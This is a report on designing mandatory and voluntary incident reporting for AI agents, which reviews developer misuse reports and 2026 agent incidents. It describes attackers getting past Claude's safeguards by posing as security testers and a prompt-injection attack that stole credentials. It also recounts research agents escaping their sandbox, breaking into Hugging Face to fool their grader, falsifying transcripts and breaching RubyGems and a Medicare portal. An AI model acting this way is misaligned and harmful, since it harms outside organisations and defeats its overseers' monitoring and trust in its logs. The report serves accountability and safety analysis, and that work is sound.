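# Mandatory and Voluntary Incident Reporting for AI Agents: Design, Precedents and Agreement Across Countries

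## What incident reporting is and what a regime must settle

Incident reporting means telling an authority, or another body that can act, that something has gone wrong. Airlines, hospitals, nuclear plants and drug manufacturers have done it for decades, partly to prevent similar incidents and partly to hold someone accountable. Incident reporting for AI is more recent. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) lists only China, the European Union, California and South Korea as having adopted reporting mandates specific to general-purpose AI (systems with many uses, such as large language models) by November 2025.

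Developers test a system before they release it, but users then find new uses for it and attackers find new ways in. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that some failures therefore appear only after release. People can learn from these failures only if someone collects them, which is the case for incident reporting.

### AI agents and the parties behind them

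An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as browsers, code or payment systems, with limited human direction. For example, an agent asked about flights and given a credit card can buy the ticket, where a chatbot would return text. An agent has a model at its core, usually a language model, and surrounding software called scaffolding, which assembles the model's instructions, passes its outputs to the tools and feeds the results back. Faults can arise in the model, the scaffolding or the tools. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives the example of a coding agent that might leave a bug in place only because the scaffolding did not show it all the error messages.

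An agent usually involves four parties. The developer trains the underlying model. The deployer puts the agent into use, often with another company's model. For example, a travel firm might offer its customers a booking agent. The tool provider supplies a service the agent uses, such as payments, and the user sets the task. One company can fill several of these roles. Wei and Heim (2025) noted in a longer version of their paper that most model developers also sell services directly to users, though they expected more intermediaries that combine models from different developers.

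### Incidents, serious incidents and near misses

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm, or crossed a limit set for it. In 2024, for example, an agent with remote access to its user's computer made system changes the user had not intended and left the machine unusable. A serious incident is one that a given law requires someone to report, so the definition varies by law. The definition in the EU's AI Act would cover a case in which a hospital's agent entered a wrong drug order and the patient died, but almost certainly not the unusable computer. A near miss is an event that could foreseeably have become an incident but did not, as when a coding agent issues a command that would erase a customer database and a permission check blocks it.

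Crossing a limit counts as an incident even if nobody is harmed, and this part of the definition matters a good deal for agents. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST and the security agencies NSA and CISA, uses the term "control incident" for an agent's significant uninstructed action that compromises the limits or oversight its operator set. (It uses "super intelligence" where most others use "AI".) A control incident can happen during development or testing and need not affect anyone outside the company. The agencies treat an action as instructed if an attacker directed it. For example, hidden text on a web page might instruct the booking agent to send a customer's card details elsewhere, an attack known as prompt injection. That is an incident, but the agencies would not regard the hijacked action as the primary cause of a control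 incident.

They also distinguish control incidents, in which the AI system is the source, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system or its information is the target. An agent that breaks into another firm's network without instruction causes both, while an agent that makes an unauthorised payment may cause only a control incident. Anthropic and Microsoft had already told NIST that existing federal definitions do not fit an authorised agent that causes harm, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), a summary of responses to a NIST consultation. The older definition covers threats to information "without lawful authority" and breaches of law or policy, so it may not cover an agent that wrecks files it had permission to edit.

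None of these terms has a settled definition. Sidhu and colleagues found that the EU and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries whose definition many others borrow) count an event as an incident only if harm has occurred, while the volunteer-run AI Incident Database also includes near harm. Wei and Heim count near misses as incidents too. There is also no agreed way to count incidents. If one faulty model makes the same mistake for a thousand customers, a register could record one incident or a thousand, which alone makes totals from different registers hard to compare.

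### Reporting, sharing and response

People often use "incident reporting" for three different activities. If a travel firm's booking agent starts charging customers twice, the firm's engineers suspend it and arrange refunds, which is incident response. The firm also notifies the authority, which is incident reporting. It may then warn other firms that use the same payment tool, which is information sharing.

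The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes these activities by timing and direction. Peers share information continuously, whether or not an incident has occurred, and this sharing depends on trust. In March 2025, the Forum's members, six large AI developers, signed a voluntary information-sharing agreement. Reporting begins when an event meets a defined test, and the information goes one way, from company to authority, usually under a legal duty. Response takes place in real time, mostly inside the affected company. Wei and Heim add disclosure, which is release to the public or to the people affected, and observe that writers on AI governance use "reporting", "sharing" and "disclosure" interchangeably.

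Confusing sharing, reporting and response causes practical problems. The Forum warns that firms will share less if joining a sharing group exposes them to reporting duties. And a duty to report does not by itself give the authority or the company enough staff to deal with the incidents reported. The Forum represents companies that mandates would bind, and it prefers to leave near misses to voluntary channels, while some researchers want the mandate to cover them. But the basic separation does not depend on the Forum's interests, since NIST, NSA and CISA also treat response, recovery and reporting as different stages. Within reporting, they list contacting affected parties, notifying government and informing the public as separate practices.

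Deployers may also have to respond to an AI failure before they can explain it. In its slides on AI incident response, In-Q-Tel (2026) advises that finding the cause can take weeks and that a deployer therefore needs a plan, before launch, for what to do with the system in the meantime. Because of the same delay, an authority that wants to hear of an event within days will have to accept a first notice that does not explain it.

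### Seven choices in the design of a regime

Wei and Heim offer the most systematic account of what a designer has to settle. They started with 22 safety-critical industries drawn from 11 earlier articles and kept those whose reporting systems were public, well documented, used by at least two kinds of reporter and not mainly meant for emergencies. Nine remained: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. Financial services was among the industries excluded. From the literature on the remaining nine, they derived seven dimensions, chosen because a designer must decide on each one to fully specify a reporting system.

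| Dimension | Options | What the designer must decide |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning; accountability | Whether reports serve to prevent a repeat or to hold someone responsible |
| Senders and receivers | Users, victims, outside experts, employees, companies, governments; regulators, other agencies, private databases | Who knows of events, and whom they would trust with a report |
| Type of incident | Safety; rights; security | Whether one channel takes all three |
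| How far the risk materialised | Hazard; situation; near miss; harm event | How close to harm an event must come before it counts |
| Enforcement | Voluntary; mandatory | Whether silence carries a penalty |
| Anonymity | Open; confidential; anonymous | Who learns the reporter's identity |
| Action after the report | Sharing; disclosure; audit; regulatory action | What the receiver does with the information |

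Proposals for AI often leave several of these open. Wei and Heim checked 30 articles that discussed AI incident reporting and found that only three addressed all seven dimensions. Twenty-one did not address anonymity, and 18 did not address whether reporting would be mandatory.

The policy goal limits most of the other choices. A company will not volunteer its mistakes to a regulator that may fine it for them, so a system built for learning tends to protect those who report, while one built for accountability tends to make reporting mandatory. Few systems pursue both goals. Wei and Heim suggest that a government that wants both may need more than one system.

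The difficulty in deciding who should send reports is that people complain to whoever is nearest. In a European Commission poll, consumers with a faulty product told the retailer or service provider 81% of the time, the manufacturer 26% and a government agency 10%. For AI agents, the nearest party will usually be the deployer. A regime must also settle who receives the reports. A regulator can force a correction, but it may be reluctant to invite reports that make its own oversight look poor. An agency without enforcement powers can more easily win the trust of those who report, but is less able to force changes.

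The type of incident matters because some incidents are riskier to publicize than others. Publicizing a safety hazard helps others prevent the system from harming people, but publicizing a security flaw can help attackers exploit the system. Most older safety systems do not cover rights harms, such as discrimination or breaches of civil liberties, perhaps because people, not machines, used to cause them.

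The scale of risk runs from hazards to situations, near misses and harm events. A hazard is a condition that enables harm, such as a dangerous capability that testers find in an unreleased model. Once that model is in public use, the hazard becomes a situation. Researchers showed, for instance, that a malicious email could make Microsoft's 365 Copilot agent reveal sensitive user information. Their discovery looks like a situation, and a system that accepted only harm events would miss it, along with most near misses. In one hospital study, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. A low reporting threshold therefore gives the receiving office far more to learn from, but the number of reports can overwhelm it.

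Industries usually require reports of deaths and serious injuries and make reporting of less severe events voluntary. Legal requirements do produce reports, and by one estimate, device manufacturers with a legal duty to report submit 90% of those in MedWatch, the US drug regulator's central database. But deaths and serious injuries are rare, so a regime that collects only reports of them will yield lessons slowly.

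Anonymity protects an employee who fears reprisal, but it makes follow-up questions difficult or impossible. When companies report under a mandate, at least the receiver normally knows who they are. The last dimension affects all the others, because reporters anticipate what will happen to them. Firms that expect an incident file to be used in a lawsuit sometimes keep less detailed records, which leaves them with less to report.

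The framework is more useful as a checklist than as evidence of which design works best. Wei and Heim drew their lessons from common practice and existing literature, mostly American, and did not weigh the costs of reporting against its benefits. They also mostly left out AI security incidents, which limits the framework's use for agents, because an action an agent takes without instruction can itself be a security breach.

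### Why agents make reporting harder

An agent's harmful act may follow a long chain of actions, and the cause may lie anywhere along it. Ezell and colleagues sort the possible causes into system factors such as training data and scaffolding, contextual factors such as an ambiguous task or a malicious web page, and cognitive errors, in which the agent misreads what it sees or carries out a step badly. A single leak of customer data can involve all three. To tell which mattered, an investigator needs the activity logs, documentation of the system, details of the tools and, where it exists, the model's written reasoning. In one test of an OpenAI agent, that reasoning openly included a plan to cheat by skipping the tests of its code. But models penalised in training for such thoughts may learn to hide them, making their written reasoning less reliable as evidence. Public incident databases rarely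 contain any of this material because they depend on voluntary submissions and the records are sensitive.

Several parties also share responsibility, and each has part of the evidence. When the booking agent pays a fraudulent hotel, the travel firm has the customer's request, the model's developer knows how it trained the model to treat suspicious instructions, and the payment company has the transaction. Sidhu and colleagues conclude that no single actor can see all the signs of harm. Each party may reasonably assume that another will report, or all may report the same event in different terms. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin on a meeting of more than 400 participants, still lists dividing responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as future work, and does not include tool providers among those parties.

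Finally, the person harmed may not know that an agent was involved. NIST, NSA and CISA mention agents that contact outsiders, move money or compromise another organisation's systems without authorisation. To the people affected, these actions look like a strange message, a fraudulent charge or an ordinary intrusion. Wei and Heim distinguish detecting an incident from attributing it to an AI system, and a victim may detect an incident without knowing that an AI system caused it.

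This is a serious gap because automated monitoring misses some incidents. In a study of generative AI cloud services cited by Sidhu and colleagues, people rather than monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. The figure covers only incidents noticed within those services, so it does not measure how many go unrecognised outside them. The US agencies recommend that organisations that train or test agents open a channel for reports from affected third parties. Such a channel helps victims who already suspect an agent and can work out whose it was.

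## What developers disclose by choice

A victim may not know that an agent was involved, but the model's developer often has a record of what the agent did, because the agent's requests pass through the developer's servers. Some developers publish part of what they find in these records, usually in reports about people who used their models for crime, espionage or deception. These misuse reports are voluntary, so each developer decides which cases to include, how much to say and when to publish.

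### Misuse reports

OpenAI has published the most reports. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that compares AI companies' safety practices, lists eight reports from OpenAI between February 2024 and October 2025. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), published in February, covers seven cases. The company's reports since then have been shorter and cover one or two operations each. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), published in June, covers two clusters of accounts. The company then reported on a Cambodian scam centre and a fake think tank in August, and on two influence campaigns in October.

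Anthropic publishes less regularly. It issued misuse reports in March, August and November 2025 and then no general one until September 2026. Google's threat intelligence team published a first analysis in January 2025 and updates in November 2025, February 2026 and May 2026. Microsoft is harder to compare, because its threat intelligence team's July 2026 report is closer to ordinary security research than to a series on misuse of Microsoft's own models. The report describes a way of attacking hotel guests through the hotel's wifi, a method Anthropic had also seen a Russian espionage group use.

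Anthropic finds cases through automated detection tools, enforcement staff, intelligence partners and open sources, according to its *Threat Intelligence* page. Investigators then work out what the user was doing and, if the evidence allows, who the user was. They ban the accounts and share what they learned with governments, partners and the public "when relevant".

Google can also see attacks from the victim's side, because it owns Mandiant, a firm that companies hire to investigate break-ins. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in May, therefore includes attacks that probably did not involve Google's model, Gemini. In one, criminals planned to exploit a previously unknown flaw to get past two-factor authentication in a popular administration tool. Google concluded that an AI model had helped them, partly because the attack code had a textbook style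 and included an invented severity score. Google alerted the tool's vendor and believes it may have prevented the attack, which would make the case a near miss.

The published cases do not show how common any kind of misuse is. Anthropic says the cases in its September 2026 report are the most notable and novel it has found, and are not typical. Its separate analysis of 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026 gives a better idea of scale, but covers only accounts that the company caught.

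A typical entry describes who the users were, what they did and what came of it. OpenAI's February report sorts its scam cases under "actor", "behavior", "completions" (what the model produced) and "impact". In one case, scammers who were probably in Cambodia ran a fake dating agency aimed at young Indonesian men. Social media advertisements led the men to an AI chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, which sent them on to Telegram. Scammers there pressed them for ever larger payments, using ChatGPT to write and translate the messages. OpenAI estimates that the network was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month, but says that its main evidence is what the scammers typed and that it could not verify their claims about targets and income.

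This problem affects every developer's reports. A developer sees what its users ask for and what the model returns, while the bank or the police see what happened to the victim. Users also move between models. In another case from the same report, a person linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan an influence operation against Japan's prime minister. The model refused, but the same user later had it edit status reports suggesting that the operation had gone ahead anyway. The status reports also described the use of AI models that the operators ran on their own machines, where no outside developer could have monitored them.

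Misuse reports also have no place for harm that an agent does without instruction, because each entry starts with a user who has bad intentions.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

The best-known agentic case in these reports began in mid-September 2025, when Anthropic detected suspicious use of Claude Code, its coding agent. Over the next ten days the company traced the operation, banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations "as appropriate" and worked with the authorities. Anthropic made the case public on 13 November, about two months after detection, in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). According to the report, a Chinese state-sponsored group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful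 intrusions.

The attackers had built software that split each attack into small technical tasks and passed them to several instances of Claude Code, which used ordinary open-source hacking tools. Each task looked legitimate on its own. The attackers also got past Claude's safety training by posing as employees of a security firm that was testing its clients' defences.

A person chose each target. Claude then mapped the target's systems, looked for weaknesses and wrote code to exploit them, and a person approved the attack. Next, Claude collected passwords, used them to move through the network and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. A person made the final decision on what to take. In one sequence Anthropic describes, Claude worked for one to four hours and needed only two to ten minutes of human attention. The company estimates that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. A shorter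 web version of the report says people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign. Claude also made things up, including passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results.

Under the US agencies' definitions, this would be a cybersecurity incident for the organisations that the group broke into, but not a control incident, because the attackers directed the agent.

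Security researchers mainly objected that they could do little with the disclosure. The report names no victims and gives no indicators of compromise, the technical traces (such as internet addresses or file signatures) that let other organisations check whether the same attackers have reached them. According to CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, the British researcher Kevin Beaumont wrote that the report contained no actionable intelligence and that existing tools could already detect the techniques. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, credited Anthropic with coming forward but wanted to see prompts, code samples and failures, without which outsiders could not tell which tasks AI had really sped up.

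Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the company had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others with which it has information-sharing agreements. It did not want to give them to the general public. There is a case for keeping indicators private, since attackers can read public reports and change whatever the reports expose. But companies outside those agreements then have no indicators to search for.

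Private sharing does not resolve Easterly's objection. Anthropic based the figure of 80 to 90% on its own analysis of request volumes, timing and activity patterns, and did not publish the underlying records. Klein also described a larger human role than the figure suggests, saying that people built the attack software, which was the hardest part. Klein thought the campaign would have taken a team of about ten without AI, but said Anthropic had not called it fully automatic because it still needed a human operator. Anthropic's web version also misstated the peak speed as thousands of requests per second. The company corrected this the next day to thousands of requests, "often multiple per second".

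### What changed in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, is much larger than the November report, which dealt with a single group. It labels more than 35 groups and covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, from cyberattacks and fraud to biological misuse. It lists indicators of compromise for several of the groups and, according to an Associated Press story carried by WDBO, includes snippets of malicious code and prompts. Both were among the details that critics had found lacking in the November report. Anthropic now also tries to assess "uplift", meaning how much faster, wider or deeper an operation ran because of AI.

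Agents do more of the work in these cases. Anthropic says AI either carried out the attack directly or coordinated it in most of the cyber operations it describes. The Russian espionage group had agents check whether security products detected its malware and, if so, rewrite it until they no longer did. Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters used agents for nearly all the work of breaking into one software provider and taking data belonging to about 200 of its customers.

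An incident authority would also be interested in a case that Anthropic could see because the attacker was using Claude. A Russian-speaking criminal used prompt injection against an AI vendor's automated testing system, planting malicious instructions in it. The system then handed over its credentials, including the vendor's keys to several developers' models. The attacker went on to try similar techniques on roughly thirty AI companies in about four days. If the attacker had run a model on their own hardware, the public record might depend entirely on whether one of those companies chose to disclose the attack.

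Anthropic does not name most of the victims. It mentions an airline, for example, where the attackers reached systems with tens of millions of passenger records. Passengers could not tell from this whether the breach affected them, and a regulator could not easily match it to any notice the airline had filed. The report does name seven Chinese AI companies that Anthropic accuses of "illicit distillation", which means using Claude's answers on a large scale, without permission, to train their own models. Anthropic argues that models copied in this way lack Claude's safeguards. But the practice also threatens Anthropic's business, and a regulator might well have left it off a list of reportable harms.

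Publication is still slow. Anthropic took up to nine months to publish cases it disrupted in December 2025, although it says it shared intelligence with authorities and partners where appropriate. OpenAI's shorter reports should reduce that delay. Some also give more detail about what users did without AI. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (OpenAI, 2026), published in August, has separate sections on "AI activity" and "non-AI activity". *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, OpenAI's October report, also covers people as well as accounts. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes how the Russian operators recruited researchers in Latin America who apparently did not know whom they were working for. But these reports mostly concern people who used ChatGPT to produce text and images, so they add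 little about agents.

### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

Developers share with one another some of the information they leave out of public reports. The main formal way they do this is through the Frontier Model Forum's March 2025 agreement, which Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI are piloting. The Forum first had to set up legal and technical arrangements so that members could talk openly without giving away intellectual property or breaking antitrust law.

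The agreement covers three kinds of information:

- vulnerabilities, meaning weaknesses that could compromise a model's safety, security or intended function, such as a way around its safeguards;
- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to frontier models or manipulate them, including who is behind them and how they work;
- capabilities of concern, meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm, for instance in biological weapons, cyberattacks or autonomous action.

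Members may use what they receive for nine purposes, all tied to safety and security, including detecting threats, testing models, improving safeguards and preparing incident response plans. For example, a member may use a rival's information to create training data that closes a known safety gap, but not to improve its model in general.

The Forum reports that the agreement's first year led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms" and helped produce practical resources on misuse. It does not say how many exchanges took place or give an example of a problem a member fixed. The Future of Life Institute also found it unclear how the agreement is implemented and used. The agreement may work well, but outsiders must rely on the Forum's own account. The Forum plans to bring in other frontier developers and explore sharing with governments.

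The agreement is a poor substitute for incident reports about agents because its categories describe models and attackers rather than events. They easily cover a trick that makes an agent leak its user's email, but they cover an agent that deletes a customer's files by mistake only if the developer traces the mistake to a weakness in the model. Most deployers and tool providers, who may have the rest of the evidence, are not part of the agreement.

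### Public incident databases

The public databases depend heavily on the press. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions and groups published reports under the incident they describe. The OECD's monitor collects news coverage automatically, and AIAAIC, an independent register of AI incidents and controversies, also relies largely on media reports. Governments may depend on the press too. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, a non-profit that wants a national US database, says in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) that the government typically learns of AI failures from media reports.

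The espionage campaign, for example, is Incident 1263 in the AI Incident Database, with 34 reports attached. Press coverage of the campaign drew on Anthropic's account, so these reports do not amount to 34 separate confirmations. The entry does include some caution, as its title contains the word "reportedly" and one of the attached articles is Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025).

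Press coverage can also introduce errors. CyberScoop's article opens by saying the hackers used Claude to breach at least 30 organisations, whereas Anthropic had reported roughly 30 targets and only a handful of successful intrusions. A register using CyberScoop's figure would greatly overstate the number of breaches.

Totals are even harder to interpret. The OECD's database showed almost 50% more incidents in October 2025 than in April, according to Bloomberg Government. AI systems may have failed more often, people may have used them more, or journalists may have paid more attention. Sean McGregor, who launched the AI Incident Database, points out that the government records aviation accidents and knows how safe flying is per mile. Calculating a comparable rate for agents would require the number of tasks they carried out, which can't be counted from news stories.

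News coverage also favours incidents that are visible or odd. One of Bloomberg Government's examples is an agent that bought eggs when its user had only asked it to check prices. Journalists are less likely to hear about an agent that pays the wrong supplier inside a company's accounts system, even if the mistake costs far more.

### How the sources compare

| Source | Who selects | Can counts be compared? | Do near misses appear? | Can outsiders check? |
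|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse reports by Anthropic and OpenAI | The developer | No, these are chosen cases | Some, such as refused requests and failed attacks | In part, where a report gives indicators or points to public material |
| Google Threat Intelligence Group's reports | Google, from Gemini, Mandiant and its own research | No, these are chosen cases | Some, such as the flaw it found before criminals used it | In part, for example by examining malware |
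| Anthropic's data on 832 banned accounts | Anthropic's automated safeguards and investigators | Perhaps over time, but not between companies | Yes, if the attempt led to a ban | No |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | The member that holds the information | It publishes no counts | Possibly, since members can share flaws before anyone exploits them | No |
| AI Incident Database | Volunteer editors, from submissions and press reports | Not reliably | Yes | The published sources, but rarely the agent's logs |
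| OECD monitor | Software that scans the news | Mainly as a measure of coverage | Not as incidents, because the OECD's definition requires harm | The news articles |
| AIAAIC | Its editors, largely from media reports | Not reliably | Some, if they caused controversy | The published sources |

Anthropic's data on banned accounts come closest to a usable count, but a rise in bans could mean better detection as easily as more misuse.

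### What developers have promised to report

A developer that publishes selected cases has not necessarily committed to reporting every serious incident to an authority. The Future of Life Institute looked for frameworks for reporting serious incidents and recorded "No information found" for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Its lists of publications end in 2025, so they omit changes made in 2026, and companies may have internal procedures that they have not published.

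The Institute found two commitments to inform governments, both triggered by a model's capabilities rather than by an incident. Anthropic had said it would notify the US government if a model needed stronger protections than the second level of its safety policy. Google DeepMind said it would aim to share information with the authorities if a model reached a critical level of capability and posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. An agent that emptied a customer's bank account would trigger neither commitment if its underlying model stayed below those thresholds.

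Companies disclosed more about incident response. OpenAI told the Institute that it has response plans with thresholds for escalation and can withdraw a model update worldwide, as it did when an update to GPT-4o made the model excessively flattering. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, said it has a named incident commander and a round-the-clock duty roster, and had held at least one live emergency drill in the previous year. It also reported a 24-hour protocol for contacting the relevant government agencies, with separate arrangements for risks such as biological and cyber threats.

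## How the agent incidents of 2026 came to light

Developers had promised to tell governments about dangerous capabilities, but not about agents that break into another organisation's systems on their own. In the summer of 2026, several developers learned that their agents had done this, mostly during training or testing. No attacker directed these agents, so the US agencies would probably class most of the events as control incidents. In practice, the companies largely decided for themselves whom to tell and when, so the year is a good test of voluntary disclosure.

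### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn a given software flaw into a working attack. The agents worked in sealed-off environments, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. A research model that the company never intended to release carried out most of the actions that followed, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. The test itself contributed to the problem because 198 of its 898 tasks were ones that no model had ever solved. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat, and 93% of the tasks that the agents later discussed with one another came from this group.

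OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart from one another and off the internet, but they left each other messages in an internal store of software packages and, on 8 July, used a flaw in that store to get online. They suspected that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, had material about the test, and they found login credentials of Hugging Face users exposed on the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of the company's production systems, ran their own code on 41 of its dataset servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's daily totals add up to 17,613 actions, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. The agents also used a customer's account at another firm, which OpenAI calls Organization 1, and broke into a customer's application on the cloud service Modal.

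Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. It cut off the agents' access on 13 July and announced on 16 July that an autonomous agent system had broken in, according to Cyber Daily's *OpenAI addresses AI agent-driven Hugging Face cyber incident* (2026). OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

On 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its own research systems. Staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside platform, and contacted Hugging Face again on 20 July. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in, and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. The companies established that they were probably investigating the same incident only after comparing this evidence. OpenAI (2026) announced its role on 21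 July.

OpenAI disclosed its model's role in the attack on Hugging Face a day after discovering it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, gave the company some credit for this but pointed out that Hugging Face had already reported the attack to the authorities. Hugging Face had also spent a week dealing with the attack before OpenAI told it the source.

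OpenAI could have acted much earlier, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) stressed when OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and getting internet access against the rules. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected a scan of the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. On 5 July, after heavy use by agents had brought down the package store, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the store offline, rebuilt it and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Agents were on the internet again the next day. According to OpenAI, its incident response leaders did not yet realise how significant the message board was.

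OpenAI did promptly notify one outside company, JFrog, which makes the package store's software. On 6 July, it told JFrog about the flaw that the agents had used. Software companies have long-standing customs for reporting a flaw to whoever can fix it, but no comparable custom for reporting that an agent has found and exploited one without instruction. OpenAI is adding a protocol for misaligned behaviour to its incident response plan, which will specify who decides on notifying affected parties.

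### What METR could and could not establish

OpenAI also let outsiders investigate. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out on the same day as OpenAI's report and is 91 pages long, compared with 37 for OpenAI's (Fortune, 2026).

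Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. The plan was for two days, but OpenAI invited them back after they asked how it had assembled the data, and again after they pointed out that the data were incomplete. They received more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' unedited reasoning. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. It had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable.

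METR found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the main message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Agents joined despite recognising that it was outside the scope of their tasks.

METR and OpenAI give different motives for the agents' attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI says the agents were trying to steal the answers to their tasks. According to METR, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers well before the attack, within hours of setting up the message board. But they wrongly believed that the scoring system would also check how they had obtained the answers, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that system worked so that they could fool it. An authority with only OpenAI's report might conclude that hiding the answers better would prevent a repeat.

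The two reports also seem to disagree about whether agents altered the logs. METR found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, making it appear that they had run a different command, though only on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. METR and OpenAI may be describing different records, but anyone using agent logs as evidence needs to know which logs an agent can alter.

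OpenAI limited METR's investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and almost everything METR read dated from 7 July or later. The scope excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, and the company's investigation and planned fixes. METR did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication and did not check its claims. It therefore could not test OpenAI's account of why staff let the evaluation continue on 27 June.

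OpenAI could also redact any non-public information other than the general scope and terms of the work. It limited METR to thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, whereas METR's private report to the company had contained more than a hundred. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, apart from redactions marked in the text. METR stands by those conclusions, but acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its decisions during drafting and redaction.

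METR could not explain why so many agents stopped early on 12 July, and OpenAI did not name Organization 1. Neither report was meant to count the other outside systems that OpenAI's agents had reached while doing unrelated work. Some of those cases became public in September.

### RubyGems

On 11 and 12 May, someone uploaded more than 2,000 packages to RubyGems, a public library of software for the Ruby programming language. A member of the RubyGems security team called this a "major malicious attack", and the maintainers closed new registrations for four days. Security companies examined the packages but could not work out what the attacker wanted, because the packages collected public information from UK local government websites.

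Four months later, on 11 September, *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx, 2026) attributed the packages to OpenAI's agents. The agents had apparently used RubyGems and a related documentation site to get information from the web. Hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their names, and a detection tool classified the packages the researchers tested as entirely AI-generated.

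This evidence is suggestive, but anyone can put "oai" in a package's name. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in a blog post with the same title, found the similarity to an earlier case more convincing. The week before, the same three researchers and a colleague had reported that agents were using disused public wikis in a similar way, and OpenAI had confirmed that those agents were its own. OpenAI responded that the RubyGems tasks were benign, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack*. The tasks OpenAI assigned may well have been benign, but its response doesn't address what the agents did.

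The agents had also tried to steal users' API keys, the credentials that let a program act for an account. Kitts and colleagues do not know whether the agents succeeded. The attempt relied on a flaw that was new at the time. RubyGems fixed it more than two months later, after someone else found it. If OpenAI had noticed the attempt in May and reported it, RubyGems could have protected its users much sooner.

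According to the researchers, OpenAI had not told RubyGems that its agents were responsible. Willison thought that either OpenAI still could not find the attack in its own records after the Hugging Face and wiki cases, or it knew and chose not to contact RubyGems. He considered both explanations bad. The chronology in OpenAI's August report covers other agent activity in May but leaves out the uploads.

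RubyGems had detected the attack within about a day but had no way to tell whose agents were behind it. The researchers could work this out only because the agents had left their packages in a public place. The researchers had no access to the agents' reasoning, so they could not say why the agents had chosen this approach.

### Australia's Medicare statistics portal

In the next case, OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent saw patient records or personal information.

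Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released in parliament. OpenAI found the breach in a retrospective review of billions of training and evaluation runs. Its security team had documented the breach by 12 August, but OpenAI did not email Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, until 10 September. The email went to an address meant for tip-offs from the public and described a "security vulnerability". As with JFrog, OpenAI used the ordinary procedure for reporting a flaw, although this time there was also a break-in by its own agent to report.

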